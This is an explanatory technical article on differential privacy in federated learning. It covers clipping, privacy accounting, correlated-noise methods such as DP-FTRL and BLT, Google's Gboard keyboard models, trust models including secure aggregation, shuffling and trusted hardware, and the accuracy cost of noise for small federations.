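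Adaptive clipping adjusts $C$ automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used a version in which each phone also reports one bit saying whether its update was shorter than the current $C$. The server computes a noisy fraction $b$ of phones that answered yes and aims for a target $\gamma$, here one half:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C \cdot e^{-0.2\,(b - \gamma)} .$$

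If 80% of the updates are shorter than $C$, the bound falls by 6%. This barely weakens the privacy guarantee, because one phone can change the count by only 1. With 6,500 phones per round and an overall noise multiplier of 7, the multiplier for the model's noise has to rise only to 7.0004. But Xu and colleagues found that a fixed bound worked as well or slightly better. With adaptive clipping, their German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. They used adaptive clipping mainly in small trial runs, to find a good fixed value for $C$.

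Trial runs on real data use up privacy too, and Xu and colleagues say that their guarantees leave out a modest amount of such tuning. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid it. Each client votes for the clipping bound that suits it best. The server adds noise to the votes, starts with the most popular choice, and then lowers $C$ in proportion to the model's error on public data. The tests used 1,000 simulated clients and gave the methods that need tuning only a third of the privacy budget for the final run. At $\varepsilon = 4$, DP-LAC classified the sentiment of sentences with 78.1% accuracy, against 68.8% for the best earlier method. But starting at $C = 8$ instead of voting, with the same lowering rule, reached 84.4% and beat the private vote in five of seven comparisons, so the lowering rule seems to be more useful than the vote.

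### What a privacy accountant computes

A privacy accountant is a program that adds up the privacy loss over a training run. It calculates $\varepsilon$ from the noise multiplier, the number of rounds, $\delta$, and how often each client can take part, so it does not need access to the data.

The accountant that came with DP-SGD, the moments accountant, bounds the averages of $e^{(\alpha-1)Z}$ for many values of $\alpha$, where $Z$ is the privacy loss of one round. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a cost per round, $\varepsilon_\alpha$, and these costs add up over $T$ rounds. At the end, the accountant picks the value of $\alpha$ that gives the best result:

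$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha > 1}\left(T\varepsilon_\alpha + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}\right).$$

For Gaussian noise without sampling, $\varepsilon_\alpha = \alpha/(2z^2)$, and choosing the $\alpha$ that minimizes $\varepsilon$ gives exactly the usual conversion from zCDP to $\varepsilon$. Random sampling reduces $\varepsilon_\alpha$ by different proportions at different values of $\alpha$, so a single $\rho$ no longer describes the privacy loss well and the accountant has to store the whole list of $\varepsilon_\alpha$ values.

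### Amplification by sampling

Random sampling improves privacy because an attacker does not know whether a client was in the round. Suppose a round guarantees $\varepsilon$ to clients in the cohort. With probability $1 - q$ the client is absent and has no effect on the output, and with probability $q$ it is present and can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The overall factor is therefore at most $1 - q + qe^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, this bound is 1.017, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.017.

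Sampling users greatly reduces $\varepsilon$ over many rounds. For a million users, with $z = 1$ and an average of 1,000 users per round, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues calculated an $\varepsilon$ of 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 8.13 after a million. If every user had taken part in every round, the zCDP formula would give about 674 after 1,000 rounds. Larger samples weaken the effect. With 10,000 users per round and the same $z$, the accountant gave 3.06 after 1,000 rounds and 187 after a million.

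These figures hold only if the server picks each client at random and keeps the choice secret. The server cannot do this with phones, because a phone connects for training only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The time of day and the owner's habits therefore largely determine which rounds a phone can join. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server must either take all of them, which leaves no randomness, or wait. Having each phone pick a random time to check in instead would have required complex changes to Google's systems. Google deployed DP-FedAvg on phones in 2020, but it could not state a meaningful formal guarantee because it lacked uniform sampling.

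### Noise that cancels itself

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) changes the noise instead of relying on amplification. Its algorithm, DP-FTRL (for "follow the regularized leader", an older method of online learning), uses the fact that the current model depends on the running total of all updates so far. An error in one update does little harm if a later round removes it. If each round adds fresh independent noise, the errors accumulate, and the standard deviation of the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

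DP-FTRL computes the running totals from a binary tree. With eight rounds, the server keeps a noisy sum for each round, each pair of rounds (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), each half (1–4 and 5–8), and all eight. The total after round 7 adds the sums for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so it contains only three pieces of noise. After round 8, the server uses the single sum for rounds 1–8, whose one piece of noise replaces those three in the model.

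The drawback is that an update from one round now enters several sums, 12 in a tree over 2,048 rounds. For the same $\rho$, the noise in each sum therefore needs a standard deviation $\sqrt{12}$ times as large. But a running total adds up at most 11 sums. In the worst case, after 2,047 rounds, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12 \times 11} \approx 11.5$ times $zC$, compared with $\sqrt{2047} \approx 45$ times $zC$ for independent noise.

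None of this depends on which clients take part or in what order. In the experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without amplification at every level of privacy. DP-SGD with amplification was more accurate than DP-FTRL at small $\varepsilon$, unless DP-FTRL used more computation.

### Counting how often a phone takes part

Without random sampling, the guarantee depends on the maximum number of rounds that any phone can join and on the minimum separation, which is the smallest number of rounds between two appearances of the same phone. Both limits matter because several updates from one phone can enter the same sum in the tree. If a sum contains two of them, the phone can shift it by $2C$, which adds four times as much to $\rho$ as a shift of $C$. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked this for trees that span several passes over the data, and later published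 corrected guarantees and results.

Google's 2023 model for Spanish in Spain, for example, trained for 1,900 rounds with a noise multiplier of 7, and each phone could take part at most three times, at least 526 rounds apart. In the worst case, a phone appears twice in the first 1,024 rounds and once soon afterwards. Each appearance enters ten sums of its own, covering 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 rounds, so the three add 30. The sum over the first 1,024 rounds contains two appearances and adds $2^2 = 4$. This gives $\rho = 34/(2 \times 7^2) = 0.35$, the figure Google published. For the 2022 version, phones could take part once every 24 hours over six days, at least 313 rounds apart. The same method gives $79/98 = 0.81$, which also matches the published figure.

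Google enforces the separation with a timer on each phone. For the 2023 model, it increased the wait from 24 to 144 hours, and the whole fall in $\rho$ came from phones participating less often. The number of phones limits how large the separation can be. Spain had an estimated 4.21 million phones, so with 6,500 per round, a phone's appearances could be at most about 647 rounds apart. Portugal had 0.83 million, and its next-word model achieved a separation of only 54 rounds, with a $\rho$ of 1.86.

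### Matrix factorisation and BLT

The tree is not the best way to arrange noise so that it cancels. Suppose the server adds noise $Z_1$ in the first round and $Z_2 - \tfrac12 Z_1$ in the second, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and have variance 1. The running total then contains noise $\tfrac12 Z_1 + Z_2$, with variance 1.25, compared with 2 if the noise in each round were independent. Reusing $Z_1$ reveals slightly more about clients in the first round, so the server must raise both variances by a quarter to keep the same guarantee. This raises the variance of the running total to 1.56, which is still below 2.

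Matrix factorisation extends this idea to any number of rounds. Let the rows of $X$ be the summed updates in each round, and let $A$ be the matrix of ones on and below the diagonal, so that $AX$ contains the running totals. The engineers choose matrices $R$ and $S$ with $A = RS$, add independent noise $Z$ to $SX$, and multiply by $R$:

$$R(SX + Z) = A(X + S^{-1}Z).$$

This is equivalent to adding the correlated noise $S^{-1}Z$ to the updates, as the right-hand side shows. The size of $S$ determines the sensitivity and the size of $R$ determines how much noise reaches the totals, so a computer can search for the pair with the least noise at a given level of privacy. Independent noise is the special case where $S$ is the identity matrix, and the tree is another special case.

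BandMF, the version that Google first used in production, sets every entry of $S$ to zero except in a band near the diagonal. With all other settings fixed, it reduced one keyboard model's $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.24. But engineers have to estimate the number of rounds and the minimum separation before training starts, and the server has to store noise for every round in the band. For a band of 400 and a model with 6.4 million parameters, the server stores 2.6 billion numbers.

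McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, adapted a more economical design, the buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) matrix, for clients that take part several times. In a Toeplitz matrix, an entry depends only on how many rounds apart its row and column are. For a gap of $i$ rounds, the BLT entry is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \omega_j \theta_j^{\,i-1}, \qquad c_0 = 1 .$$

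The server needs only $d$ buffers, each the size of the model. Every round, it subtracts a weighted sum of the buffers (with weights $\omega_j$) from the fresh noise. It then shrinks each buffer by its factor $\theta_j$ and adds the difference to that buffer. Four buffers were enough in practice, so eight numbers (four weights and four factors) describe the entire matrix.

In a simulation with a known schedule, BLT and BandMF were almost equally accurate, predicting 23.1% and 23.2% of next words correctly at $\varepsilon = 2$, compared with 22.5% for an improved tree. On real phones, BLT often had a clearer advantage. For an Indonesian model, replacing the tree with BLT reduced $\varepsilon$ from 9.29 to 3.93 with no loss of accuracy. For a Spanish model, $\varepsilon$ was 3.46 with BLT and 4.82 with BandMF. The engineers had configured BandMF for a separation of 400 rounds, but the actual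 separation was 296. In Brazil, where the separation was longer than planned, the two values of $\varepsilon$ were closer, at 1.25 and 1.32. BLT's main benefit seems to be that it is less sensitive to wrong estimates of the separation.

### Google's keyboard models

To McMahan and Thakurta's knowledge, the Spanish model of February 2022 was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal guarantee. It had 1.3 million parameters, and Google trained it for 2,000 rounds over six days with 6,500 phones per round. By 2023 Google had launched more than twenty models with guarantees and decided to require them for all future keyboard language models. Xu and Zhang (2024) report more than 30 such models, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. The table shows some of these models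 together with later ones from McMahan, Xu and Zhang.

| Model | Noise | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, next word, 2022 | Tree | 8.9 |
| Spain, next word, 2023 | Tree, with longer separation | 5.37 |
| Spain, next word, 2024 | Matrix factorisation | 3.42 |
| Brazil, next word, 2024 | Matrix factorisation, over 12,000 phones per round | 0.994 |
| Portugal, ranking of candidate words, 2024 | BLT | 8.19 |
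| Mexico, ranking of candidate words, 2024 | BLT | 11.58 |

The first figure depends on the conversion formula. Google originally reported $\rho = 0.81$, and $\rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$ gives $\varepsilon = 9.4$. A tighter conversion,

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha > 1}\left(\alpha\rho + \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta) - \ln\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\right),$$

reaches its minimum near $\alpha = 6.1$ and gives 8.9. Since the noise is Gaussian, the exact formula for the Gaussian mechanism also applies, and it gives about 8.5. Google's 2023 table lists $\varepsilon = 9.01$ for $\rho = 0.89$, which matches the exact formula. Measured the same way throughout, the first improvement to the Spanish model was therefore from 8.5 to 5.4, slightly less than the table suggests.

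*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) states that all of the keyboard's production language models trained on user data now have differential privacy guarantees, and that Google has replaced the older models without them. Ten years earlier, nobody had trained such a model privately. The guarantees vary greatly in strength. Apart from the tiny allowance for $\delta$, an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.7 for the Brazilian model and about 107,000 for the Mexican model.

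### Does the privacy loss have to keep growing?

All these calculations add up the privacy loss over rounds, so with constant noise and clients that keep returning, the total grows without limit. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, argue that this estimate is too pessimistic. They use Gaussian differential privacy, which states a guarantee as the difficulty of telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by $\mu$. Under ordinary composition, $\mu$ grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but their bounds on $\mu$ level off for any loss function whose gradient changes smoothly.

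One of their bounds applies when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t$. After $T$ rounds, $\mu$ is at most $\sqrt{2 - 1/T}$ times its value after one round. Ordinary composition already gives this result, because the squared losses add up to a multiple of $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, which never exceeds 1.65. The total levels off because the updates shrink while the noise stays the same, which also makes the model learn less with each round.

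Their bound for a constant learning rate would be more important, but it appears to fail in a simple case. Suppose a client's only record pushes the model in the same direction by the same amount every round. This happens with a linear loss function, which satisfies their smoothness condition. After 100 rounds, the record has moved the model 100 times as far as after one round, but the accumulated noise is only 10 times as large. The record is therefore ten times easier to detect, and it keeps getting easier to detect as the number of rounds grows.

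The privacy loss can stop growing if the training algorithm keeps the parameters within a fixed region, because this limits how much one record can change the model. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), which studies training over radio channels whose natural interference supplies the noise, proves such a bound on the loss and calls the limited region the key technical condition. If the region becomes infinitely large, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result under the same condition and includes the effects of sampling both devices and records.

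Sun and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack. After 1,000 rounds, it identified all ten target clients without noise and three with moderate noise. With weaker noise, the number identified was still rising at the end, from six to seven over the last 200 rounds.

Even a correct bound of this type covers only the final model. Someone who sees every intermediate model can subtract each one from the next to get another noisy measurement of the same record, so the privacy losses add up as before. The server and clients see these models in ordinary federated learning, so stopping the growth in privacy loss would require hiding them, for example by training inside a trusted execution environment. Such an environment is hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator.

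## Who has to be trusted to add the noise?

In DP-FedAvg and DP-FTRL, the server receives the clients' updates and then adds the noise. This arrangement is called the central model of differential privacy. The guarantee limits what anyone who sees the resulting models can learn about a client's data, but not what the organisation that runs the server can learn. Clients have to trust that organisation to add the noise correctly, use only the noisy result and keep intruders out.

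Other arrangements need less trust. In the local model, each client adds enough noise to protect its own data before sending anything. In the distributed model, each client adds a small share of the noise, and cryptography lets the server see only the noisy total. In the shuffle model, each client adds a little noise and an intermediary shuffles the messages so the server cannot tell who sent which. The table compares them on the task of counting the yeses among 10,000 people's yes-or-no answers with $\varepsilon = 1$.

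| Model | What the server sees | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Every person's true answer | 1.4 |
| Local | A randomised answer from each person | 96 |
| Distributed | The noisy total | 1.4 |
| Shuffle | Randomised answers in random order, without names | About 6, with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ |

### One count, with and without a trusted server

In the central model, the server counts the yeses and adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, the same noise distribution the hospital used for its patient count at $\varepsilon = 1$.

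The standard local method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions that people might not answer honestly. Each person's phone replaces the true answer with a coin flip 54% of the time and otherwise sends the truth. Someone whose true answer is yes then sends yes with probability 0.73, and someone whose true answer is no sends yes with probability 0.27. The ratio of these probabilities is $e$, as $\varepsilon = 1$ requires.

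If the true answer is yes for 3,000 of 10,000 people, the server receives about 4,076 yeses on average. It would receive about 2,689 if nobody's true answer were yes, and each true yes raises the average by 0.46. The server therefore subtracts 2,689 and divides by 0.46, which gives 3,000 on average. But each report has a variance of $0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.197$, so the number of reported yeses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.197} \approx 44$. Dividing by 0.46 gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 96 people.

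The gap grows with the number of people because, in the local model, each person's randomness has to be enough to hide that person on its own, however many others join. The variances add up, so the standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{n}$. In the central model, noise added once to the total protects everybody. With a million people, the local error is 960 and the central error is still 1.4.

As a share of the population, the local error falls from about 1% with 10,000 people to 0.1% with a million. Local noise can work for common answers in very large populations, but an error of 960 would hide a word that only 500 of a million people type. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) report in *SoK* that a local system at Google failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

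A better local method would not eliminate this gap in accuracy. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proves that the error of any purely $\varepsilon$-private local count grows at least roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, unless the protocol uses many rounds of messages. Federated training has the same problem. If each of 6,500 phones adds noise with standard deviation $zC$ to its own update, the sum contains about 81 times as much noise as if the server added it once.

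### Secure aggregation with shares of the noise

Secure aggregation hides each client's number with random masks that cancel in the sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C hold 1, 0 and 1 and calculate modulo 100. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 12. A calculates 1 + 37 + 81 = 119 and sends 19. B calculates 0 − 37 + 12 = −25 and sends 75. C calculates 1 − 81 − 12 = −92 and sends 8. The three numbers they send add up to 102, which becomes 2, the sum of the original numbers.

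- A sends $1 + 37 + 81 = 119$, which becomes 19.
- B sends $0 - 37 + 12 = -25$, which becomes 75.
- C sends $1 - 81 - 12 = -92$, which becomes 8.

The server adds the messages 19, 75 and 8 to get 102, then takes the remainder after dividing by 100, which is 2, the correct total. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99.

The server would still learn an exact total, which has no differential privacy guarantee, so each client also adds a share of the noise before masking. With 10,000 clients, each share needs a standard deviation of only 0.014, because the total noise then has a standard deviation of $0.014 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1.4$. A share this small would not hide one client's yes or no, but the mask does. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) points out that dividing the noise among the participants gives the accuracy of the central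 model without a trusted aggregator.

Model updates are harder to handle, because the masks work on whole numbers and updates contain fractions. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) solved this in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* by having each client convert its update to whole numbers before adding noise. The client clips and scales its update, then rotates it so that no single coordinate is unusually large. It rounds every coordinate up or down at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%, and adds a whole-number version of Gaussian noise. The sum of the clients' noise does not follow exactly the same distribution as a single large noise term, but Kairouz, Liu and Steinke proved that the difference is extremely small. With 16 bits per coordinate, the method nearly matched the accuracy of central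 Gaussian noise.

The masks rely on cryptography, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break them. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the original definition of differential privacy, which doesn't limit the attacker's computing power. Capano and colleagues add the chance of such a break to $\delta$ and consider that chance negligible at normal key sizes.

The practical drawbacks are larger. *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy* (Jiang, Wang and Chen, 2022) reports tests in which secure aggregation took 86% to 91% of the training time. It is also hard for clients to jointly produce the correlated noise of DP-FTRL, because that noise depends on the noise added in earlier rounds. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) says that such difficulties have left distributed training less accurate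 than central training.

### Missing clients and fake ones

If a phone loses its connection during a round, its share of the noise is missing from the total. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by training an image classifier with 100 simulated clients, 16 per round, whose availability followed records from real phones. They had planned for a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 6$, but the actual $\varepsilon$ had reached 8.6 by round 150. On this task and a harder one, stopping when the budget ran out reduced accuracy by 19% to 29% compared with training without privacy.

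When clients drop out, the server cannot add their missing share of the noise, because clients who distrust it must assume that it has already looked at the total. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a cautious solution, in which every client adds enough noise to protect the total even if only the minimum number of clients needed to complete the round remain. Whenever more clients stay, the total has more noise than it needs.

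Jiang and colleagues instead let clients add too much noise and then remove the excess. Suppose a cohort of 16 clients must tolerate four dropouts and the total noise needs a variance of 1. Each client adds noise with variance 1/12, made up of several independent pieces. If all 16 stay, the total variance is 16/12, so the server subtracts a piece with variance $1/12 - 1/16 = 1/48$ from each client's noise, which leaves a total of 1. Each client sends the server only the short random seed that generated the piece, because the piece itself can be as long as the model.

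A client that colludes with the server can reveal the noise it added, so only the noise from honest clients protects privacy. The guarantee from Kairouz, Liu and Steinke therefore depends on how many clients are honest. If half the cohort colludes, the standard deviation of the remaining noise is 29% lower than that of the full noise.

A dishonest operator could also invent the other clients. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator placing one real user among simulated ones that all report zero. The total is then the real user's value plus that user's tiny share of the noise. Secure aggregation does not prevent these attacks, called Sybil attacks, because it only hides individual numbers within a sum. Jiang and colleagues propose that devices sign their messages with registered keys, and that the server prove it chose the cohort at random. That would make it hard to simulate thousands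 of phones, but users would have to trust whoever registers the devices. The local model avoids the problem because a client's own noise protects it even if every other client is fake.

### Shuffling

The shuffle model keeps the simplicity of randomised response but needs much less randomness. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol in which each phone sends one bit through a service that shuffles all the messages. The server learns only how many yeses and noes arrived, so a few random answers are enough to hide everybody's true answer, and the error does not grow with the number of people.

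For 10,000 people with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, each phone needs to replace its answer with a coin flip only about 0.7% of the time, compared with 54% in the local model. About 70 answers are then random, and the error has a standard deviation of about 6.

*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) proved a general bound on how much privacy local methods gain from shuffling. If each of a million people sends a report with a local $\varepsilon$ of 1, its formula gives the shuffled collection an $\varepsilon$ of 0.13 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. With 10,000 people, the formula gives 1.4, which is no better than the local guarantee. *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) gave a simpler, nearly optimal analysis that also covers local guarantees with a positive $\delta$.

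Fake messages do not weaken the shuffled guarantee as long as enough users are honest, because the honest users' random answers still hide one another. The calculation must therefore count only honest users. *Differential Privacy for Network Assortativity* (2025) states the more important condition that the shuffler must not collude with the data collector. If the two colluded in the example above, only each person's own rare coin flip would protect them, which corresponds to a local $\varepsilon$ of about 5.7.

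One safeguard is to pass the messages through a chain of servers run by different organisations. Each server removes a layer of encryption and shuffles the messages again, so only one of them has to be honest. But shuffling helps more with some tasks than others. Cheu, Smith and colleagues proved that if each person sends only one message, finding the most common of many attributes requires exponentially more people than in the central model.

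### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) allows noise to be added centrally without trusting the operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the operator cannot read it, and signs a statement of which code is running. A phone can check this statement before it sends any data. If the approved program adds all the noise, none is lost when clients drop out. The noise also protects a user whose whole cohort is fake, because the program adds the same amount however many clients are real.

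Google first used this approach in Gboard, to find popular words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the earlier method, which relied on local noise, took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. Its local guarantee was also weak, at $\varepsilon = 10$ per device per day, which adds up to 70 over a week under basic composition. With TEEs, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, about 1.1, per device per week.

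### Google's 2026 training system

In September 2026, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, extended the approach to training. Google already uses the system for Gboard models, and it works as follows:

1. The phone downloads an encryption key and an access policy. The policy contains the complete training program, written in Python, and digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it.
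2. The phone checks that the policy appears in a public log, along with the software of the service that manages the keys. It then encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them once.
3. The key service, which itself runs in TEEs, releases decryption keys only to TEEs whose software matches the policy.
4. One TEE runs the training program, sharing the work with others, and releases only noisy versions of the model.

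The public log lets outside experts read every program that may touch the data, even if they do not own a participating phone. It also stops Google from showing different policies to different users, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. In the older training system, people could, with some effort, inspect the code on their phones, but they could not verify what the server did.

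The key service also keeps a record of what each program has released. If a program publishes a model every ten rounds and the machine fails in round 206, training can restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Restarting earlier would let the operator publish the same round several times with fresh noise and average out the noise. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, and nobody can decrypt the uploads after that.

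In this design the training data leave the phone, though many people regard keeping data on the device as the defining feature of federated learning. Google's researchers had already proposed a new definition in 2024, based on whether clients control which programs use their data and how those programs anonymise the results. It does not depend on where the computing happens. A hospital that chose federated learning to keep its records on site may reasonably reject that definition.

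### Which phones take part

Moving training to the server greatly increased the number of phones that contribute. For a Japanese model, the old system trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. During that time, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

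Under the old system, phones that were available often, or at unpopular times of day, were also more likely to join a cohort, so the model learned more from people with particular charging habits. More rounds would not necessarily correct this bias, because the same phones would keep returning.

With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The server could fetch any upload at any time, so it could use them almost equally in training. The 3,000 rounds had room for 19.5 million contributions, an average of 1.1 per upload, compared with 2.3 per contributing phone in the old system. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data. Some bias probably remains, because only phones that become available during the collection period can contribute.

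### How the schedule reduces the noise

An even schedule also improves privacy, because each phone takes part fewer times and at longer intervals. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English model after 5,000 training rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Both systems used DP-FTRL with matrix factorisation.

| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that one phone could join | 8 | 3 |
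| Fewest rounds between its appearances | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new schedule therefore needs 46% less noise for the same guarantee. Accuracy should improve slightly more than the noise reduction alone would achieve, since the engineers can also tailor the noise matrix to a schedule they know in advance.

In the live test, Google gave the new English model to 3.5 million devices and compared it with the production model on another 3.5 million. The new model had $\rho = 0.215$. The production model had $\rho = 0.641$, after an adjustment to make the two noise methods comparable. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

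At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the exact formula for Gaussian noise converts these values of $\rho$ to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.1 for the new model and 7.5 for the old one. Apart from the allowance for $\delta$, an attacker's odds can now grow by a factor of at most about 63, down from about 1,800. That is a real improvement with no visible loss for users, although 63 is still a weak limit. Google tried only one configuration for each model, so further tuning may improve the results. The largest model it has trained this way has 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

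### What users still have to trust

With TEEs, users still have to trust someone, but that trust is divided between Google and the chip maker. Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues accordingly assume that the chip maker and the operator do not collude. Users also have to trust the app on their phone, whose behaviour no TEE verifies. Somebody also has to read the programs in the public log, because a phone can check that a program is there but not whether it adds the right noise.

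The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so the privacy guarantee can't include amplification by sampling, which requires the selection to be secret. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads, or fetching more than the program needs, to hide which ones it uses. Either method would allow a stronger guarantee with the same noise.

A more serious weakness is that encrypted computations can leak information through side channels, outward signs such as the length of a message or the amount of memory in use. Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave such attacks as a reason to prefer distributed noise. Google's own researchers (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) found in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that a hypothetical insider could still use some of these signs to get around the differential privacy guarantee.

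Google now uses noise here too, adding a random amount of padding to messages between its machines so that their length satisfies differential privacy. The researchers also propose randomising when a program requests more memory. These defences apply to counting queries. The timing of messages and the pattern of memory access remain open problems. Eichner and colleagues had already ruled physical attacks on the chips out of scope because they knew of no defence. They suggest eventually combining TEEs with cryptography that splits the data between several parties, so that breaking into one chip would not be enough to expose anyone.

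## How much accuracy is lost when clients or records are few?

Hiding one client's contribution to a total takes the same amount of noise whether ten clients contribute or ten thousand. The server then divides the total, including the noise, by the number of clients. A large federation can therefore protect its clients with little loss of accuracy, but in a small one the noise can be far larger than the useful information in the clients' updates.

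### Noise and signal in one round

Once the server in DP-FedAvg has divided by the number of clients, $m$, the noise has a standard deviation of $zC/m$ per coordinate. A vector of $d$ independent coordinates is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as a typical one of them, so the noise in the average has a length of about

$$\frac{zC\sqrt{d}}{m} .$$

The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most $C$, and reaches that only if every client pushes the model the same way. For a model with a million parameters and $z = 1$, the noise compares with this maximum as follows:

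| Clients per round | Length of the noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | $100\,C$ |
| 1,000 | $C$ |
| 10,000 | $C/10$ |

Lowering $C$ shrinks the noise and the longest possible signal by the same factor, so it does not improve the ratio. The same formula applies to DP-SGD inside one hospital, with $m$ as the number of records in a batch.

Google's Spanish keyboard model of 2022 was trained with 6,500 phones per round and $z = 7$. After averaging, each piece of noise in the tree was about $1.2\,C$ long, which is longer than any possible average update, but the model was still good enough to launch.

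### Why training can survive noisy rounds

Random noise in a million dimensions is almost perpendicular to the update. Along the update's own direction, its standard deviation is only $zC/m$. With ten clients and $z = 1$, that is a tenth of $C$, although the whole noise vector is 100 times as long as $C$. The rest of the noise moves the model in directions unrelated to the update, which does little harm if the model's error barely changes in most of them. Smaller training steps also help, because the harm from noise grows roughly with the square of the distance it moves the model. Halving the step halves the progress but cuts that harm to about a quarter.

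Noise also averages out over time. If the clients' updates consistently point in the same direction, combining 100 rounds raises the ratio of signal to independent noise tenfold. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a heart-risk system that uses this effect. Its server smooths each update using earlier ones, which the paper calls a "temporal denoiser". Smoothing is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

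But extra rounds do cost privacy. If every client joins every round, as hospitals often do, spreading a fixed $\rho$ over 100 rounds instead of one requires ten times as much noise in each, and this exactly cancels the gain from averaging. The noise accumulated over the whole run, relative to the largest possible signal, is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{m\sqrt{2\rho}},$$

however many rounds there are. In simulations by Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, the error first fell with more training iterations and then rose again. Phone makers are better off, because later rounds can bring in phones that have not taken part before.

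### Averages from 200 and 20,000 records

The loss is easier to calculate for a simpler task. Suppose a hospital has $n$ patients, each with $d$ measurements scaled so that the patient's vector has a length of at most 1, and wants to estimate the average for the population they come from. The patients are only a sample, which causes a squared error of about $1/n$. One patient can move the average by about $1/n$, so each coordinate needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$. Squaring this and adding up $d$ coordinates gives, apart from constant factors,

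$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 n^2} .$$

The second term, the error from privacy noise, exceeds the first, the sampling error, when $n$ is below $d\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, a hospital therefore needs about 14 records per measurement before the noise adds less error than sampling does. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it needs about 1,400.

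Better algorithms can't remove this loss of accuracy. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy* that the best possible error for private linear regression is $\sqrt{d/n} + d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. When squared and rescaled to vectors of length 1, this error has the same form as the formula above.

The table applies the formula to a hospital with 200 records and one with 20,000, both protecting individual records with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. It gives the error from noise as a multiple of the error from sampling.

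| Measurements per patient | 200 records | 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.07 |
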